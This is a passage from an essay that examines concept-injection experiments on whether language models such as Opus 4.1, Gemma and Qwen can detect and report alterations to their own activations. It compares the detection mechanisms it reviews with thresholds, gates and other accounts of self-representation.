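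Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found no such increase on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random vectors were harder to notice, and Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, which Lindsey acknowledges the experiment doesn't show directly. The indirect argument is that a vector for bread would by itself lead a model to write "bread", not "yes", so a model that answers "yes" must first have represented something about its state as unusual.

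### A rule that prints a sentence

Singh and colleagues reply with a much simpler machine, a rule that would print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation vector passed a threshold.

Suppose the length is normally between 95 and 105, and is 100 when an experimenter adds a vector of length 60 at right angles to the activations. The new length is √(100² + 60²), or about 117. A threshold of 110 would detect this injection and give no false alarms. The rule's report would be accurate, caused by the injection, and independent of earlier output. It would also meet Lindsey's indirect test, because injecting a vector for bread would make the rule print a sentence that doesn't mention bread.

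The rule does respond to the machine's own activations. But Singh and colleagues argue that a detector wired to a sentence fully explains the machine's behaviour, so the report's accuracy gives no reason to think that the machine represents its state as a state. They compare the detector to a bimetallic strip like the one in the room thermostat. Following William Ramsey, they hold that calling the strip a representation adds little unless a system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. The words "my activations" aren't evidence of self-representation either, because a programmer chose them, and the rule would respond to the same activations if the sentence said "it is raining" instead.

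Like other arguments from simple machines, this one works only if there is a reason to deny that the machine represents itself. On the function account, the rule represents the machine's activations as altered because the programmer put it there to indicate that, just as the lamp in the two-sensor thermostat was there to indicate the relay. The rule can also be wrong. If the injected vector points partly against the existing activations, with a cosine of −0.3, the length stays at exactly 100 and the rule prints nothing. So the example shows that accurate reports are not enough for the kind of introspection Singh and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't show that the rule has no self-representation at all.

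### A prompt in place of an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's activations were unusual on the same trials where somebody had altered them, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model detected either the unusual activations or the alteration. Singh and colleagues added a third condition in which nobody altered the activations, but the prompt began with a series of instructions to be obsessed with a concept, for example by thinking about it constantly. A model that detects alterations to its activations should not report an injection in this condition.

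In one version, the models could answer only yes or no when asked whether there had been an injection. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each of three models reported one.

| Model | No intervention | Concept injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 36 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 11 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often with a prompt alone as with a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's results most clearly, also mistook prompts for injections.

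In another version, the models could also answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt, and none of them reliably distinguished this from an injection. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" on 40 per cent of the injected trials and "prompt manipulation" on 38 per cent. On trials where only the prompt had been manipulated, it answered "injection" 17 per cent of the time and "prompt manipulation" 28 per cent, and otherwise said that nothing had happened. Llama-3.1-8B chose each of the three answers about a third of the time in both conditions. Qwen2.5-72B said that nothing had happened on every prompt-only trial and on 91 per cent of the injected ones, and Qwen-3-32B also strongly favoured that answer.

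Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The results fit this, but failing the third condition is strange, because the manipulation is printed in the prompt and a model could identify it just by reading. A model that doesn't may have misunderstood the task, in which case its answers are weak evidence of what it detects. The injections also differed from Lindsey's. Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, where the activations are probably still close to the words of the prompt, so an injection there may resemble a change in the text.

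Singh and colleagues add that passing their test would not prove second-order representation, meaning a state that represents something about another of the model's states. A model might recognise a distinctive mark that injections leave, which would only be a better version of the threshold rule. Conversely, a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, just as a person can be aware of feeling anxious without knowing whether the cause is an exam or too much coffee. They think settling the matter will require evidence about how the model is organised inside.

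### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per cent, but neither named the right concept on more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple".

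Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its responses. Correct guesses usually came later, at an average of up to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly without identifying it, and that the right word comes later because the continuing injection makes the model more likely to say it.

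Their controls also raise doubts about whether the alarm concerns the model itself. While injecting concepts into Qwen, they asked it other questions in the same format. At one setting, it reported on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often, but at many layers it was as likely to report a thought injected into another model, about which it had no evidence, as one injected into itself.

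At some early layers, Qwen reported injections into itself much more often than injections into another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence of direct access to its own states, but later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about another model was longer, and when they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, Qwen reported few injections with those too. Some of the difference remained with a short prompt about another model, but that prompt used an unfamiliar format.

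Only Qwen's activations can set off Qwen's alarm, just as only the fly's own commands reached its visual system. But the questions in this experiment specify whose activations they are about. When the same alarm makes Qwen answer yes to a question about another model, Qwen isn't using the alarm as information about itself in particular.

A model might also mistake an injection for something in its input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) addresses this possibility with models that accept pictures. It credits a model with "clean introspection" only if the model reports an injection, identifies the concept, and does not also claim to see that concept in the picture. A model that claimed to see bread when the picture contained none would be misrepresenting the picture, whatever it also reported about its thoughts.

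### How the detectors work

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that detect injections. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected 38 per cent of injections on average and gave no false alarms on trials numbered 1 to 10. (Some other numbers did cause them. When the prompt announced "Trial 30", the model reliably reported a thought about apples.)

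The researchers found two important groups of features, which are patterns of activity extracted with a separately trained tool. The first group, called evidence carriers, is most common just after the point of injection. Each evidence carrier becomes more active as the injection pushes the activations in a direction that feature responds to. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group of them has much effect. The second group, called gates, is in layer 45 and later. Gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they push the model to answer no. Evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

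A simplified version has one gate and two carriers. The gate starts at 10. One carrier subtracts 2 for each unit of push to the right, and the other subtracts 2 for each unit to the left:

gate = 10 − 2 × (push to the right) − 2 × (push to the left)

Suppose the model answers yes when the gate falls below 5. Without an injection, the gate is at 10 and the answer is no. A push of 4 units in either direction lowers it to 2, and the answer is yes. Strong injections also suppress real gates, whether the vector or its opposite is used. This explains why, for 23 per cent of the pairs of easily detected concepts that Macar and colleagues tested, the model detected both the difference between the two vectors and its exact opposite. A simple shift towards "yes" along one direction cannot explain that result.

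When the researchers reset the leading gates to their no-injection levels during injected trials, the detection rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell injected trials from uninjected ones first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

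The detector seems to fire more often than the models report. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 11 to 64 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models denied detecting anything, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more probable relative to "no" in the middle layers. So a success rate of 20 per cent may reflect a model's habit of denying that it has thoughts as much as it reflects the detector.

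Macar and colleagues also ruled out the length of the injected vector as the reason the model detects some concepts and misses others. The model detected "trees" on 97 per cent of trials but never detected "monuments".

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested the idea of a length threshold more directly. Yes-or-no questions are a problem because injections can make a model more likely to say yes in general, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes. Zou and colleagues instead gave models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label. They used concepts that had been easy to locate in earlier trials. Qwen3-4B was right on 54 per cent of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B on 44 per cent and Gemma-3-12B on 66 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The models wrongly gave a label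 on 11, 37 and 12 per cent of trials without an injection. Accuracy on injected trials fell below 10 per cent with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, whereas a rule that measured only length would have done equally well with both.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the label. When the researchers combined the middle-layer heads' activity from an injection at one word with the later heads' activity from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the word used for the later heads. They could also change the label by redirecting the later heads to a different word. These models therefore carry information about where in their own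 processing a change occurred, as well as whether one occurred.

### Whether the detectors are more than thresholds

These mechanisms are more elaborate than Singh and colleagues' rule because they combine many weak signals, respond to direction as well as size, and, in Zou and colleagues' models, help to locate the change. But the yes-or-no part still behaves like a threshold. When Macar and colleagues gradually changed an injection from the average undetected vector towards the average detected one, detection stayed low, then rose steeply and levelled off.

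Something that has a threshold can still be a representation. A nerve cell also fires only when its input is strong enough. In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues deny that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They hold that detecting a change inside oneself is introspective access if the report depends on the change, is arrived at internally and doesn't merely translate the change into words. This is a reasonable definition of access, but it doesn't specify what the signal is about.

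Singh and colleagues suggest looking for further evidence that the signal responds to the whole range of cases its supposed content covers, that it can be distinguished from the cue that triggers it, and that other processes use it as information about the model, for example to express doubt.

The evidence about length partly separates the signal from one obvious cue, but the evidence about range is ambiguous. If the signal means "my processing is unusual", it should respond to an obsessive prompt as well as to an injection, which would explain the mistakes that Singh and colleagues found. We would expect the same mistakes if the signal meant only that the conversation was odd.

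The evidence about use is weakest. Many of the gates respond to text just before or within negative answers of all kinds, so their usual function seems to be producing the answer "no". Ordinary training involves no injections, so it could not have selected the gates for detecting them. On the function account, the gates no more represent an injection than a branch that happened to lodge over a bath's drain represents the depth of the water.

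Models trained to detect injections have a better claim to self-representation. Rivera and Africa trained models to do this in *Steering Awareness* (2025), and Singh and colleagues report that a trained model detected 95.5 per cent of injections without a false alarm. Its detector exists because it indicates injections. Singh and colleagues excluded such models from their own tests because training may install a mechanism for just one task. That is a good reason when testing for a general ability to introspect. But a mechanism for just one task can still self-represent on the function account, which attributes self-representation to the thermostat's lamp.

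Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in normal use. In one task, a model with a router, a component that chooses among many small subnetworks for each token, had to report which of 256 subnetworks a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. In another, the model had to report how uncertain it had been about the next token, the uncertainty that entropy neurons adjust. Geiping found that models could learn to make such reports without becoming less capable, and compared the ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

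However, a correct report may not come from reading the state. A parallel circuit might work out the same result from the same text. Similarly, a lamp connected to a second metal strip would light whenever the thermostat's relay was supposed to close, whether or not it actually closed. If the relay's contacts welded together, this lamp would go out as the room warmed, while a lamp worked by a lever on the relay would stay lit. Geiping thinks distinguishing parallel circuits from second-order ones is as difficult as the original question about introspection. But the welded contacts suggest a partial test. Researchers could change the state without changing the text, then check whether the report changes to match. Concept injection does this for artificial states, and researchers could do the same with the router's choices.

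In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model seems to use information about its earlier states for something other than answering questions about injections. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended.

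The model seems to compare a word in its reply with its earlier activations, much as a speakerphone compares the sound at its microphone with the echo it expects. This comparison has a use that the injection detector lacks, because it separates words the model produced from words somebody else put there. It can also be wrong about the model, which makes it a better candidate for self-representation. When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word, it made the same kind of mistake as the paralysed electric fish that treated an outside pulse as its own.
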